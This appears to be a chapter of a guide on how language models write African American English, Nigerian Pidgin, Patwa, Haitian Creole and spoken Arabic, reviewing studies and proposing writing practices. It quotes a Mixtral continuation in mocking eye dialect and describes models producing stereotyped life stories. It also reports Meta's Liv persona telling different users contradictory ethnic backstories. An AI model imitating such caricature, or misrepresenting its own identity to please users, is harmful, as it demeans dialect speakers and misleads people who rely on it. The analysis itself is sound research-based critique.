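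Transcribers can be selective about whose speech they write in dialect. *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (Funderburk, 2022) describes a New Deal project that collected life stories in the American South in the 1930s. Its mostly white staff were supposed to record every narrator's way of speaking, but they wrote dialect for 85 percent of Black narrators and only 45 percent of white ones. In a related project, the folklorist John Lomax had asked interviewers of formerly enslaved people to put idiom ahead of exact pronunciation, but also to respell words that sounded notably different from "the usual". He didn't say whose speech was usual, so the interviewers decided for themselves.

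In the 1970s, partly in reaction to this, leading oral history centres began to recommend transcribing in Standard American English. That removed the mockery but also the dialect. Developers make the same trade when they limit a chatbot to standard English. Funderburk's guide for the Margaret Walker Center, a Black history archive at Jackson State University in Mississippi, avoids both errors. Transcribers there keep a narrator's grammar and choice of words but don't spell speech phonetically.

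Some folklorists have resisted such rules. *In Defense of Literary Dialect*, a reply to an earlier article by Preston, argues that his respelling rules would undermine the study of folklore as "artistic verbal performance". That objection is fair for a storyteller whose timing and pronunciation are part of the art, but it doesn't apply to an assistant explaining how to store sheets, because the explanation isn't a performance.

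The better objection is that speakers respell their own words. Tatman, a linguist at the University of Washington, found that Twitter users in several dialect regions spelled words as they pronounced them, such as "awn" for "on". They did so systematically, and more in some styles than in others. Language Hat's *Leonard, Twain, and Corsican Spelling* describes a contrast the anthropologist Alexandra Jaffe drew between American respellings like "wuz", which mostly mark stigma, and Corsican, where writers spell each regional dialect in its own consistent way and readers accept the differences. The deciding factor is therefore whether a community writes this way itself or outsiders do it for them.

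### The Mixtral output, line by line

When a model relies on respelling, its writing can come across as mockery, as one interview continuation did to an annotator. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* prints the continuation in full. Mixtral-8x7B had instructions to continue in AAE and took over from the interviewee mid-sentence, just after the conversation had mentioned "lots of drugs".

In "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", "fo'" represents a pronunciation without the "r" that some AAE speakers use. "Tuh" isn't distinctive, because nearly everyone says "to" that way in the middle of a sentence. "Ya feel me?" is a slang tag that adds no information.

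The next sentence begins "But ah managed tuh keep mah grades up" and ends "even though ah wuz livin' in dat kinda environment". The vowel in "ah" and "mah" is real too, but many white Southerners share it. "Wuz" is eye dialect in the strict sense. "Dat" shows a different consonant, and people across the English-speaking world say "livin'" in casual speech. In ordinary spelling, the last clause is "even though I was living in that kind of environment", which is standard English.

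The third sentence says that education was always important to the speaker and ends "no matter whut else wuz happenin'". Most Americans already pronounce "what" as "whut". Readers also have to work out that "made su'" means "made sure". Mixtral left the longer words, "education" and "prioritize", in their normal spelling. The sentence could come from a college application, but the respelling around those words turns it into a joke about its writer.

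The only AAE grammar is in the fourth sentence, in "it ain' jus 'bout where yuh from". Many vernaculars have "ain't", but the missing "are" in "where you from" follows the AAE rule for dropping the copula. The rest of the sentence is a slogan about where you want to go in life. Mixtral added this uplifting moral, though the reference to drugs came from the interview.

The passage ends with "An' ah knew ah wanted tuh go far, ya dig?" The tag "ya dig" is decades older than the first slang tag, so the speaker seems to belong to two generations.

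Mixtral respelled 34 of the 77 words but used only two features of vernacular grammar. Ten of the respellings ("tuh" six times, "wuz" three times and "whut" once) represent the way most Americans say the words anyway. If the normal spelling were restored, little of the dialect would remain besides the slang.

Mixtral's respelling probably came from its training text, which may include novels, old transcripts and parodies in which outsiders wrote down Black speech. It did not come from the examples in the prompt, which were taken from CORAAL, the collection of interviews with AAE speakers. *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) describes the transcripts as orthographic, meaning that they use ordinary spelling instead of trying to capture sounds.

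A believable continuation needs very few dialect features. "It was real hard for me to concentrate, but I kept my grades up" has no distinctively AAE grammar, and neither did many of the turns that real speakers produced in the interviews. The example also ends without stating a moral.

### Mock language

Parodies of Black speech were common online well before chatbots. In *Mock Ebonics*, Ronkin and Karn (1999) studied web pages that made fun of AAE after the Oakland school board's decision, and analysed nine of them (about 226,000 words) in depth. They found that the parodists systematically altered spelling, grammar, meaning and the way speakers address each other to present the dialect as defective English. Mixtral's text has the same kind of spelling without any sign of hostile intent.

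Intent may matter less than it seems. In *Language, Race, and White Public Space*, Hill (1998) examined what she called Mock Spanish, the joking use of Spanish by white Americans. It includes "el cheap-o", "no problemo" and deliberately bad spellings like "Grassy-ass" for "gracias". She argued that speakers use these phrases to present themselves as relaxed and funny, but also send a message they would deny, because the joke works only if the listener can call up an image of Spanish speakers as lazy, corrupt or dirty. For example, "mañana" is a funny way to say "later" only to someone who knows the stereotype that Mexicans put things off.

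In Hill's example from the film *Terminator 2*, a boy wants the cyborg to talk like a person, so he teaches it to say "No problemo" and "Hasta la vista, baby". The borrowed Spanish makes the machine likeable to the audience. But a Chicana businesswoman told Hill that Mock Spanish first sounds like an effort to be nice, until you realise "there's something nasty underneath". A company that gives its chatbot a few phrases of AAE to make it seem warmer is doing much the same as the film, and users who speak AAE may dislike the effect.

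Hill collected her examples from conversation, advertising and greeting cards, and she supports her interpretation with interviews and reactions from lecture audiences. This evidence shows how the jokes can work, but not how many listeners hear them that way. She also found borrowing from AAE harder to study than Mock Spanish. Phrases from minstrel shows, such as "Sho' nuff", are easy to spot, but white Americans have adopted so much else from AAE that a phrase like "What's happening?" may no longer sound Black to them, though it may still sound Black to Black listeners. A list of banned phrases would catch the minstrel phrases but miss many other borrowings.

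Correct grammar doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini continued another of the interviews in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* with a speech about a school where the teachers "be lookin' out for the kids". The habitual "be" is correct, yet an annotator strongly agreed that a chatbot saying something like this would be offensive. The study doesn't record why, but the speech later praises the school for celebrating "our culture", which sounds more like advertising than something a parent would say.

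### An order of choice

When a user has asked for dialect, a model can choose its features in roughly this order.

1. **Local spelling and words for things.** Use the spelling that people in the place use, and call objects by their local names. A reply about packing a car in India can call the boot the "dickey".
2. **Grammar, sparingly.** Add a feature only where its meaning fits and speakers would accept it from an assistant. One or two in a short reply are usually enough.
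3. **Respelled pronunciation, only where the community writes it so.** Scots writers have long used "cannae", and a reply in Scots can too. A spelling that changes no sound, like "wuz", never belongs in a reply.

Words come first partly because models handle them better than grammar. When Oh and colleagues had models write freely in a given dialect, the models did worse on grammar than on vocabulary and spelling, although the scores came from another model and are only a rough guide. A wrong word is also less likely to cause a misunderstanding than wrong grammar. An Australian who reads "aubergine" instead of "eggplant" will still know what to buy, but a misplaced habitual "be" can change what an instruction means.

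But a model should prefer local nouns to exclamations, and it should not use slang unless the user asks for it. "Hot press" names a thing, while an exclamation such as "savage", which the Irish raters considered equivalent to "excellent", gives the assistant a personality. The Australian guidelines for the system even include "nah yeah" as a replacement for "yes" in answers. An Australian would probably understand it, but someone asking whether a medicine is safe with alcohol should not have to work out whether "nah yeah" means yes.

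For AAE, the first step often yields little, so the model has to rely more on grammar. An example is the user who asked whether her mother could double her pressure pill after missing a day, then wrote "say it how we talk". The model could answer: "No, she shouldn't take two. Tomorrow she can take her regular pressure pill at the regular time. If she missed more than one day, or she not feeling right, call her pharmacist or her doctor."

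The only distinctive grammar is the missing "is" in "she not feeling right". The sentence about the dose has no dialect features and doesn't need any, because an AAE speaker could also say "she can take". If the user finds the reply too stiff and asks for more dialect, the model can write, for example, "she ain't feeling right" without changing the instruction about the pill.

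## Writing in creoles and spoken Arabic

When someone writes in a creole or in the Arabic of their city, the model first has to choose which language to reply in. A reply in African American English can share nearly every word with standard English and still sound right to its speakers, but a French paragraph with two Haitian Creole words in it is still French. The model then has to choose a way of spelling the language, and several creoles and spoken forms of Arabic have competing spellings, or none that people agree on.

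Getting the language wrong also does more harm to these readers. An AAE speaker who gets a reply in standard English can nearly always read it. But according to the Jamaican Language Unit at the University of the West Indies, campaigners told Jamaica's parliament in 2001 that many citizens lack competence in English, the language of most state services. Many Haitians have the same difficulty with French, and many Arabic speakers with little schooling have it with formal Arabic. If a model silently switches to the standard language, these readers can get a correct answer that they can't use.

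### Two ways of writing Nigerian Pidgin

Nigerian Pidgin, or Naijá, has about 120 million speakers, including second-language speakers. Nigerians call it a pidgin, but some linguists class it as a creole because it has native speakers. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Shode and colleagues, 2024) compares two written forms, the BBC's and Wikipedia's. The BBC has published news in Pidgin since 2017 for readers across West Africa, including Ghana and Cameroon. Volunteers write the Naijá Wikipedia, which dates from 2022, and try to stay close to how Nigerians speak.

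The BBC style renders "Two persons in the car were injured" as "Two pesin in di car dey injured", while the Wikipedia style has "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto". The BBC version follows English word order and keeps most of the English words. The Wikipedia version starts with "na", which emphasizes the injury, and uses "moto" for "car".

Adelani and colleagues call the BBC's form West African Pidgin English and use Naijá only for Wikipedia's. The division is less sharp than these names make it seem, since *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection of translated speech, describes Naijá as part of the West African Pidgin English continuum. Readers of one form can generally understand the other.

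To find out which form models write, the researchers took 500 sentences from the Naijá Wikipedia and had a bilingual speaker translate them into English. A professional translator then put the English into the BBC style, so every sentence existed in both forms. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 translated the English into each form, with no examples, one example or five. The table gives GPT-4o's chrF++ scores, which measure how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column gives the score for the English sentences themselves.

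| Target | English left as it was | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC style | 73.4 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Wikipedia style | 51.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4o scored barely higher than untranslated English. The 23-point gap between the two forms therefore mostly reflects how close the BBC style is to English. The last column gives better evidence of a bias, since five examples raised the score by about 8 points for the BBC style but only 3 for the Wikipedia style.

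The outputs for one sentence, about people doing what was expected "in their different areas", show this. The Wikipedia version has "for dia difren aria" and the BBC version has "for dia different areas". GPT-4o wrote "for their different areas" with no examples and "for dia diffren areas", still a mixture, with five. With five examples it also replaced "give" with "dash", which usually means to give as a present, although the people in the sentence had earned the money.

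Spelling accounts for part of the low Wikipedia score. The measure penalises "money" where the human translation has "moni", but a Nigerian reader would hardly be confused. The translator also worked from English, which probably kept the BBC versions closer to English. Still, news that the BBC itself wrote in Pidgin was also much closer to English than the Wikipedia text was.

Adelani and colleagues attribute models' bias toward the BBC's form of Pidgin to the amount of text on the web, which has about 160,000 sentences in that form and 25,000 in Naijá. They add that the BBC's form appeals mostly to educated Nigerians who also read English, while Naijá reaches a wider public. If so, models write in the form whose readers could mostly use English instead.

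Neither form has an official spelling. Two Wikipedia editors told the researchers that they follow rules recommended by linguists and prefer words from Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Other writers make their own choices, so one online Bible has "Den di Word kon shange to pesin" where another has "Di Wod kom bikom human bin". *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, reports that the same words appeared in standard English spelling and in several Pidgin spellings, which its researchers had to reconcile before they could train a system.

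A model can follow a Pidgin speaker's own spelling when it replies. Someone who types "Abeg, explain inflation for Pidgin" uses spellings close to English, so the BBC's conventions will look familiar. A developer serving a particular group can choose text in the form that group reads. In *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts*, Nwogo, Ihianle and colleagues (2026) trained a model on their own Pidgin collection for teaching and had native speakers assess its cultural fit.

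### Nigerian English is a separate request

A model can also confuse Nigerian English with Pidgin and so exaggerate the variety, as ChatGPT-4 did with the academic abstract in the experiment that Ugwuanyi takes from the linguist Maria Kuteeva. Another linguist, Christian Mair, observed that ChatGPT often slips back into American English after a request to keep to standard British English. These are informal observations of older models, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often. If a user asks for a text "the Nigerian way" and the purpose doesn't make clear whether they mean Pidgin or English, the model should ask.

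### The two spellings of Jamaican Patwa

Patwa has a specially designed spelling system that few Jamaicans use. The lexicographer Frederic Cassidy created it for a dictionary in the 1960s, and in 2009 the Jamaican Language Unit published an updated version, now known as Cassidy/JLU. Each letter or fixed pair of letters stands for one sound, with no silent letters. Forrester (2020), in *Writing Ms. Lou Right*, prints a stanza by the poet Louise Bennett in her own spelling and in this system. Her line "River flood but water scarce" becomes "Riva flod bot waat skiers".

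Forrester, a linguist, argues that spelling based on English makes Patwa look like bad English, while a system of its own shows that it is a separate language. He also points out that the informal spelling is inconsistent, even in Bennett's work, which many Jamaicans treat as the model. Language planners agree with him. The Gleaner (2023) reported that an editorial team planned a dictionary with Cassidy/JLU headwords to help standardise Patwa. The Patwa Wikipedia adopted Cassidy/JLU spelling in its *Jumiekan Patwa spelling policy*.

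Public schools have never taught the spelling that linguists recommend for Jamaican Patwa, and most Jamaicans have not adopted it, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Google Translate adds Jamaican Patois as supported language*. An episode of the podcast Carry On Friends describes fluent speakers who struggle to read it. Ordinary users may therefore find informal spellings like "tings" easier to read. These spellings aren't caricature in Patwa, because Jamaicans themselves write it this way.

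The model also has to choose how far its Patwa should be from English. *JamPatoisNLI* (2022) describes a range from speech very unlike English to speech very close to it. The paper reports a test in which Patwa sentences were rewritten step by step toward English and models were asked whether one statement followed from another. In one example, all three models answered correctly once the verb was in English, although the rest of the sentence was not. The Patwa Wikipedia is written at the end of the range furthest from English. That suits a project meant to establish a written language, but an assistant should stay close to how its user writes.

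Models can produce Patwa that speakers find acceptable, at least when they have an English text to work from. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences and had it rewrite standard English test questions in what they call Jamaican English, with informal spelling. Native speakers rated a sample 6.37 out of 7 for preserving the meaning and 6.28 for fluency. However, the raters had no human translations for comparison, and rewriting an arithmetic problem gives a model little opportunity to add the stereotypes that can appear in a speech or a story.

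Google Translate has also added Patwa, though this doesn't settle how Jamaicans will spell it. Kadian Walters, a linguist quoted in *A step in the right direction* (Morgan, 2025), welcomed the addition because it raises the language's status, which matters to campaigners who want Patwa to become official alongside English.

The user who wanted a toast for her grandmother's eightieth birthday will read it aloud, so the best spelling is the one she can read without stumbling. The model could write "Granny, yuh raise wi good". The Cassidy/JLU spelling, "Grani, yu riez wi gud", sounds the same, but the informal version is safer unless she writes in that system herself.

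### Haitian Creole and the pull of French

The spelling decision is much easier in Haitian Creole. It is an official language of Haiti and has an official spelling, so a model should write "Pòtoprens" for the capital, not "Port-au-Prince". Users follow the official spelling less strictly. One prompt in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (Clervilsson and Guo, 2026) has "lot" for "lòt" ("other"). A model has to understand such spellings but doesn't need to copy them.

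Clervilsson and Guo first tried several families of models. Most of the small and medium-sized ones could write a coherent story in English but only a few coherent sentences in Creole. Mistral's models did best, so the researchers used two of them for the main tests. Even Mistral's early stories contained many French words and inconsistent spelling, and sometimes read like the work of a French speaker who had just started learning Creole. The researchers had to revise their prompt repeatedly to get more natural text.

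In one test, the models had to fill a gap in a Creole sentence with a dish, festival, place or other item that a Haitian would expect. Native speakers wrote most of the lists of accepted answers. The larger Mistral model gave Haitian answers less often than the medium one, so a developer can't assume a bigger model will write better Creole. Both sometimes used French forms of Haitian place names. Only exact matches with the lists counted, so some apparent gaps in cultural knowledge were failures to use the Creole name.

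The medium model also wrote stories in Creole about characters with Haitian or French names. A Haitian called Wilson washes with water from a container and puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes. A Frenchman called Hugo wakes with a slight headache after a late film and drinks black coffee. The adjectives most typical of the Haitian characters included "hardworking", "resilient" and "generous", while the French ones were "thoughtful", "methodical" and "melancholic". Having the same model pick the adjectives may have sharpened the contrast, but the researchers' own reading broadly supported it.

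This flattering kind of stereotype also appears in models' AAE, and correct spelling doesn't prevent it. A bedtime story in Haitian Creole doesn't have to be about a child overcoming poverty; it can be about one who loses a toy or dislikes her soup.

### Spoken Arabic beside a written standard

Arabic speakers live with diglossia, the use of one variety of a language for formal purposes and another for everyday life. Schoolbooks, official documents and news use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Children learn the Arabic of their region at home and MSA later, if they go to school for long enough.

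The spoken varieties also differ greatly from one another. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to Spanish and Romanian. It also gives the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian, and the three versions have no word in common. "I want" is "urid" in MSA, "ayez" in Egyptian and "biddi" in Jordanian.

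*AL-QASIDA* separately measures abilities that a single score would mix up: whether a model answers in the right variety (fidelity), whether it understands messages in that variety, and whether its own text is fluent and accurate (quality). It also tests translation between dialects and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The study covers nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the Arabic of eight countries from Morocco to Kuwait.

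Two programs measured fidelity. One estimated how far a reply was from MSA, and the other how likely it was to come from the right country:

fidelity = P(the reply is dialectal) × P(the reply is from the country requested)

Suppose a model answers a Syrian in clearly dialectal Arabic, and the first value is 0.9. The sentence would be equally normal in Jordan, so the second value is 0.5. The fidelity score is their product, 0.45, although a Syrian would find nothing wrong with the reply. A score below 0.5 is therefore not necessarily a failure. The researchers also calculated a regional version that accepts neighbouring countries' dialects.

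Almost all scores were below 50 percent, and overlap between neighbouring dialects doesn't explain most of that. The researchers read the replies and found that the models wrote pure MSA by default and only occasionally something more dialectal. When a prompt in English asked for a particular dialect, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 13 percent, and it did so for only half of the dialects. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic.

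The models were much better at translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect. Two Egyptians and a Syrian also judged replies from Cohere's Command R+ and from GPT-4o. They found the replies fluent and responsive to the request, but mostly in the wrong variety of Arabic. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could write dialect but tended not to. Adding five example exchanges to the prompt made Command R+'s replies more faithful to every dialect they tried, without retraining the model or steering its internal workings.

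Reluctance was probably just part of the problem. The models also seem to have had only a rough idea of where a dialect and the standard differ. Their translations between MSA and the dialects often scored no better than the untranslated text, much like GPT-4o's first attempts at Pidgin.

### Newer models and the right country

The strongest models no longer respond in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) when a prompt asks for dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversations about daily life in 13 countries. Twenty-six native speakers had revised 3,471 dialogues in MSA and translated each into the local dialect. GPT-5 chose the culturally appropriate reply in about 94 percent of the MSA dialogues and 95 percent of the dialect ones, so it understood both equally well on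 this task.

When GPT-5 translated the dialogues from MSA into dialect, its text was as far from MSA as the native speakers' versions, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hala-9B, a small model built for Arabic, scored 0.06, leaving the text almost entirely in MSA. Developers who choose a small model because it specialises in Arabic may still get MSA instead of dialect, as in 2024.

Models still have difficulty writing the dialect of the right country. The researchers named a dialect and asked each model for the next turn of a dialogue. A language identification program identified the requested dialect in 45 percent of GPT-5's turns and 51 percent of Gemini's. The true figures are probably higher, because neighbouring dialects overlap and the program recognised only 72 to 76 percent of the same models' MSA turns as MSA. GPT-5's turns got a quality score of 0.96 out of 1, but GPT-5 assigned that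 score itself, and automatic judges of dialect are unreliable.

Every prompt in this test named the variety, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 answers in Moroccan Arabic when a Moroccan simply writes to it in Moroccan Arabic.

A model should generally answer a message in dialectal Arabic in the same dialect. Robinson and colleagues point out that a reply in formal Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) to an informal message sounds unnatural even to people who know MSA well. If a woman in Cairo asks in Egyptian Arabic how to get a stain out of a shirt, the model should answer in Egyptian, just as it should answer a Patwa question in Patwa. If she wants a letter to a ministry, the model should write it in MSA, because officials expect it, but can still discuss the draft with her in Egyptian. None of these studies surveyed Arabic speakers about what they prefer.

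### Checks for a writer

The first step is to name the variety precisely. "Arabic" and "Nigerian" are too broad. Descriptions specific enough to guide a model include "Egyptian Arabic, as people in Cairo write it in messages" and "Patwa in informal spelling, about as close to English as the user's message". A developer can put such a description in the prompt, with a few examples by native speakers. If the user's message fits several countries, the model can use language they all share and ask which one is meant only if the difference would affect the answer.

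The model should then pick one spelling and keep to it. Readers can cope with varied spelling across many writers, but it looks careless within a single reply. In Haitian Creole, the model should use the official spelling. In Pidgin and Patwa, it should follow the user's spelling and check its draft for mixed pairs such as "di" and "the" or "yuh" and "yu". The Arabic dialects have no standard spelling either. In the 13-country collection, the dialect half was slightly shorter than the MSA half but contained more different words, about 30,900 compared with 22,100. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that varied spelling is one reason.

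When a model doesn't know how to say something in a creole or spoken Arabic, it shouldn't fill the gap from English, French or Modern Standard Arabic. A Pidgin explanation can keep the word "inflation", but the grammar around it should be Pidgin. "Inflation is when di prices of goods are increasing" is an English sentence with one word respelled. "Inflation mean say price of tins dey go up, so di same money no fit buy wetin e dey buy before" is Pidgin throughout. If a model can't build a sentence without relying on the standard language, it should try a simpler one.

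When a model can't express something even in simpler sentences, it should tell the user. Suppose a woman asks in Haitian Creole whether she can take two medicines together, and the model knows the answer but not how to express one of the warnings in Creole. Using a French word could obscure the most important part of the warning, and the model shouldn't assume that she reads French. It should give the parts it is sure of in short Creole sentences, with doses in figures, and say plainly that it can't explain the remaining warning well in Creole. It can ask whether French or English would help, and tell her not to combine the medicines until a pharmacist or someone else who speaks Creole has explained the warning.

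## Writing for a character or in the user's own voice

When a model answers a question as itself, it needs very little dialect, and most speakers in the studies preferred it that way. But a character in a novel who is talking to her brother may say "ain't" in every other line and use slang that would sound absurd from an assistant. Restraint is also wrong for a user's own message, because toning down her dialect changes how she sounds to people who know her.

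### How three models write Black speakers

Deja Dunlap and Thomas McCoy of Yale University compared models' Black characters with real speakers in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o-mini each play an African American man or woman from a named city who tells their life story to an interviewer. Each model did this 1,000 times. The models also wrote tweets in African American English (AAE), 250 at a time.

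Programs then counted seven grammatical features in the models' text, in the CORAAL interviews with AAE speakers, and in a sample of about 110,000 tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection of mostly 2013 posts that were probably in AAE. Three of the features are new here: "done" for a completed action ("I done lost my wallet"), double comparatives ("more happier") and double modals ("we might can go"). The first table gives each feature's count per 10,000 sentences in the interviews.

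| Interviews | Human speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Missing copula | 354.7 | above the human rate | 290.6 | 633.5 |
| Completed "done" | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| Double comparative | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Double modal | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

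The second gives the same counts for the tweets.

| Tweets | Human writers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| Missing copula | 254.6 | 98.3 | 254.3 | 254.8 |
| Completed "done" | 13.5 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 3.3 |
| "Ain't" | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |
| Negative concord | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |
| Double comparative | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
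| Double modal | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The models underused most features but overused some, and the pattern varied by model and task. When writing as an interviewee, GPT-4o-mini almost never used "ain't" and used negative concord at about 4 percent of the human rate. In tweets, it used habitual "be" twice as often as people did. Llama used "ain't" in one out of eleven tweet sentences, compared with about one out of forty for people, but used habitual "be" at a tenth of the human rate. A novelist who tells a model to use more or less dialect may therefore fix one of these problems and make another worse.

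Dunlap and McCoy write in their introduction that Llama used habitual "be" 14 percent as often as humans did. Their table gives 46 percent for the interviews and 10 percent for the tweets, so the 14 percent is probably an error.

Only the tweet prompt asked for AAE. The interview prompt gave the character's race, gender and city and asked for natural speech. Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, or don't speak it to an interviewer, so it isn't a mistake to write a character who uses little of it.

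Some of the counts are also unreliable. The program that looked for missing copulas correctly classified 96 percent of the sentences in a small hand-checked sample. But only about 3.5 percent of the human interview sentences were missing a copula, so a program that never found any would have scored about as well. It also listed "me" and "him" as subjects, which suggests that it wrongly counted phrases like "made me happy" as dialect.

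The human figure for double modals looks wrong too. In the main count they are nearly as common as habitual "be", but when Dunlap and McCoy drew ten random samples from the same interviews to check whether the counts were stable, habitual "be" was about 40 times as common. "Ain't" was nearly as common as negative concord in those samples, compared with a sixth as common in the main count, so Gemma may have overused it by less than the table suggests. These discrepancies could not explain the largest gaps, such as GPT-4o-mini's near-total avoidance of "ain't" in the interviews.

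The models also used the features with different subjects than people did. People most readily used habitual "be" after "everybody", but no model did so in the interviews. Gemma used "ain't" after "it" roughly eight times as often as people did, possibly because "it ain't" is a convenient way to start a life lesson, and the models' characters often gave them.

### The same life story every time

Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews and 250 tweets from each model. The tweets' subjects were mostly unobjectionable, but the interviews repeatedly told the same life story. The character grew up in a poor neighborhood with drug dealers and sirens, often with a single parent. Gemma's narrator said their father "wasn't always around". Basketball or the military offered a way out, and GPT-4o-mini's narrator said of basketball, "It was an escape." Many of the characters later became activists or mentored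 young people. The interviews also repeated whole phrases from one another.

The models' tone was upbeat, especially GPT-4o-mini's. Dunlap and McCoy scored each sentence with a program that rates emotion from −1 to 1. The average was 0.135 for the human interviews, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers didn't count the themes, read the real interviews for comparison or ask for characters of other races. Some of the people in CORAAL surely grew up poor, and some novelists want a character who did. But the reading does show that, given only a race, a gender and a city, the models produced much the same past for people who should have had nothing else in common.

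Most of the lines that Dunlap and McCoy print as stereotyped, such as "He wasn't always around," are in standard English, so better grammar would not have removed the stereotypes. A developer could correct every misplaced "be" in these interviews, and a thousand characters would still be looking for a way out of the neighbourhood.

Examples of real speech don't solve the problem either, at least judging by some older models. *Vernacular?* (Aich, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and a small Mistral model for opinions on the police, marijuana users, racism, Black Lives Matter and affirmative action. The models had to answer "in African-American English only", in at least 200 words. Some prompts also included one or two transcripts of Black speakers giving their opinions on YouTube.

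The transcripts often changed the models' opinions. After reading a speaker who was positive about the police, for example, the models were positive too. But they still used spellings like "dey" and "fo sho" and expressed stereotyped views, although the transcripts contained no stereotypes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made up anecdotes as if they were playing a character, although the prompt didn't ask for one. GPT-4o mentioned a cousin in the police who was "doing his best to help the community", and GPT-4 called marijuana a gift from Mother Earth.

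Aich and colleagues identified the stereotypes by reading only a few answers per model. They measured dialect with a program that looks for words typical of tweets from areas with many Black residents. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.26 when the prompt required AAE, and was no higher when the prompt included the transcripts. "Fo sho" could well raise the score, so the rise is poor evidence of better AAE.

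Newer models also add traits when a prompt gives a character's race but no personality. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had three models, including GPT-5-nano, fill in two psychological questionnaires as AI companions of different races. Asian male companions scored as more submissive than white male companions in all three models, and Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male companions scored as more aggressive than white ones in the open-weight models. The questionnaires are made for people, and a model's answers to them may not match what it would write in a story. Still, no dialect was involved, so the traits must have come from the racial label.

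A public example is Liv, an AI profile that Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram as a "proud Black queer mama of two". In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah recalls that Liv urged her to "spill the tea" and said it had a Black father from Georgia and a white mother with Polish and Irish roots. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it named Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Meanwhile, Fortune (2025) reported, Liv was telling a white user that it was Italian American. Meta took the profile down while Attiah was still chatting with it.

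Liv also told Attiah that no Black people had worked on it. Attiah was careful not to take its word for that, since a chatbot isn't a reliable source on who built it. Liv's changing family history is better evidence because users could compare the versions it gave them. Liv had an identity and the details that usually go with it, but no consistent past to draw other details from.

Removing every cultural detail would also be a mistake. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use AI companions, and some disliked obvious racial signals but still expected a companion of a given background to answer differently from others. A believable character has a background, but also a job, a bad knee and everyday opinions.

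### Revising a short scene

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which Denise, a Black woman from Baltimore, phones her brother about their mother's seventieth birthday party. In the first draft, Denise says, "Mama be working doubles, and she ain't never let these streets have us." The grammar is right for the dialect, but the novelist never mentioned streets, a woman of seventy is probably not working double shifts, and the line leaves out the party.

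The model can revise the scene in this order:

1. Settle who Denise is before deciding how she talks. She is 46 and repairs scanners at a hospital. She paid the deposit on the hall, and her brother promised to confirm the booking.
2. Decide what happens. He has forgotten, and she finds out at half past four.
3. Set the amount of dialect by the listener. To her brother she says, "You ain't called the hall? I told you they be closing at four." When her supervisor rings in the middle of the argument, she says, "The scanner's down until Thursday. I've ordered the part."
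4. Test each trait. Imagine that Denise speaks standard English and that nothing else about her has changed. If the only reason for a trait disappears, cut it.
5. Apply the same spelling rules to everyone. If the white manager of the hall also says "gonna", the text should either spell it that way for both of them or for neither.

The third step follows real speakers such as Foxy Boston, the teenager who used less dialect with a white stranger than with a Black interviewer she knew. Denise shifts more than Foxy did, which is reasonable for a work call. Not every line to her brother needs dialect, since the speakers in De Timmerman and colleagues' samples often went several turns without any of the best-known features.

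In the fourth step, the model cuts the double shifts and the streets, because nothing in the request called for them. It keeps the forgotten booking. If the novel is about a family that gets by on double shifts, the model keeps those too, since the novelist chose them. It shouldn't replace a poor character with a rich one to prove that it isn't prejudiced.

The fifth step guards against the New Deal transcribers' habit of respelling Black speakers' words more often than white speakers'. It also rules out using eye dialect only for Denise. If a novelist wants phonetic spelling for a reason, as many Scottish novelists do, the model should follow the novelist's system.

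A single scene, such as one about a character who plays basketball, can't show whether a model relies on a stock character. A developer should ask the model for twenty characters who speak the dialect, with different cities, ages and jobs, then remove the names and read the results together. If half the characters have escaped a hard past, the model needs more specific instructions about who these people are.

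### What Black writers say about their writing tools

Most people who write in dialect do so in everyday messages, such as texts to family, rather than in fiction, and the software that gets in their way is usually autocorrect. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used spellcheckers, autocorrect or ChatGPT. Basoah also led the video experiment with AAE speakers.

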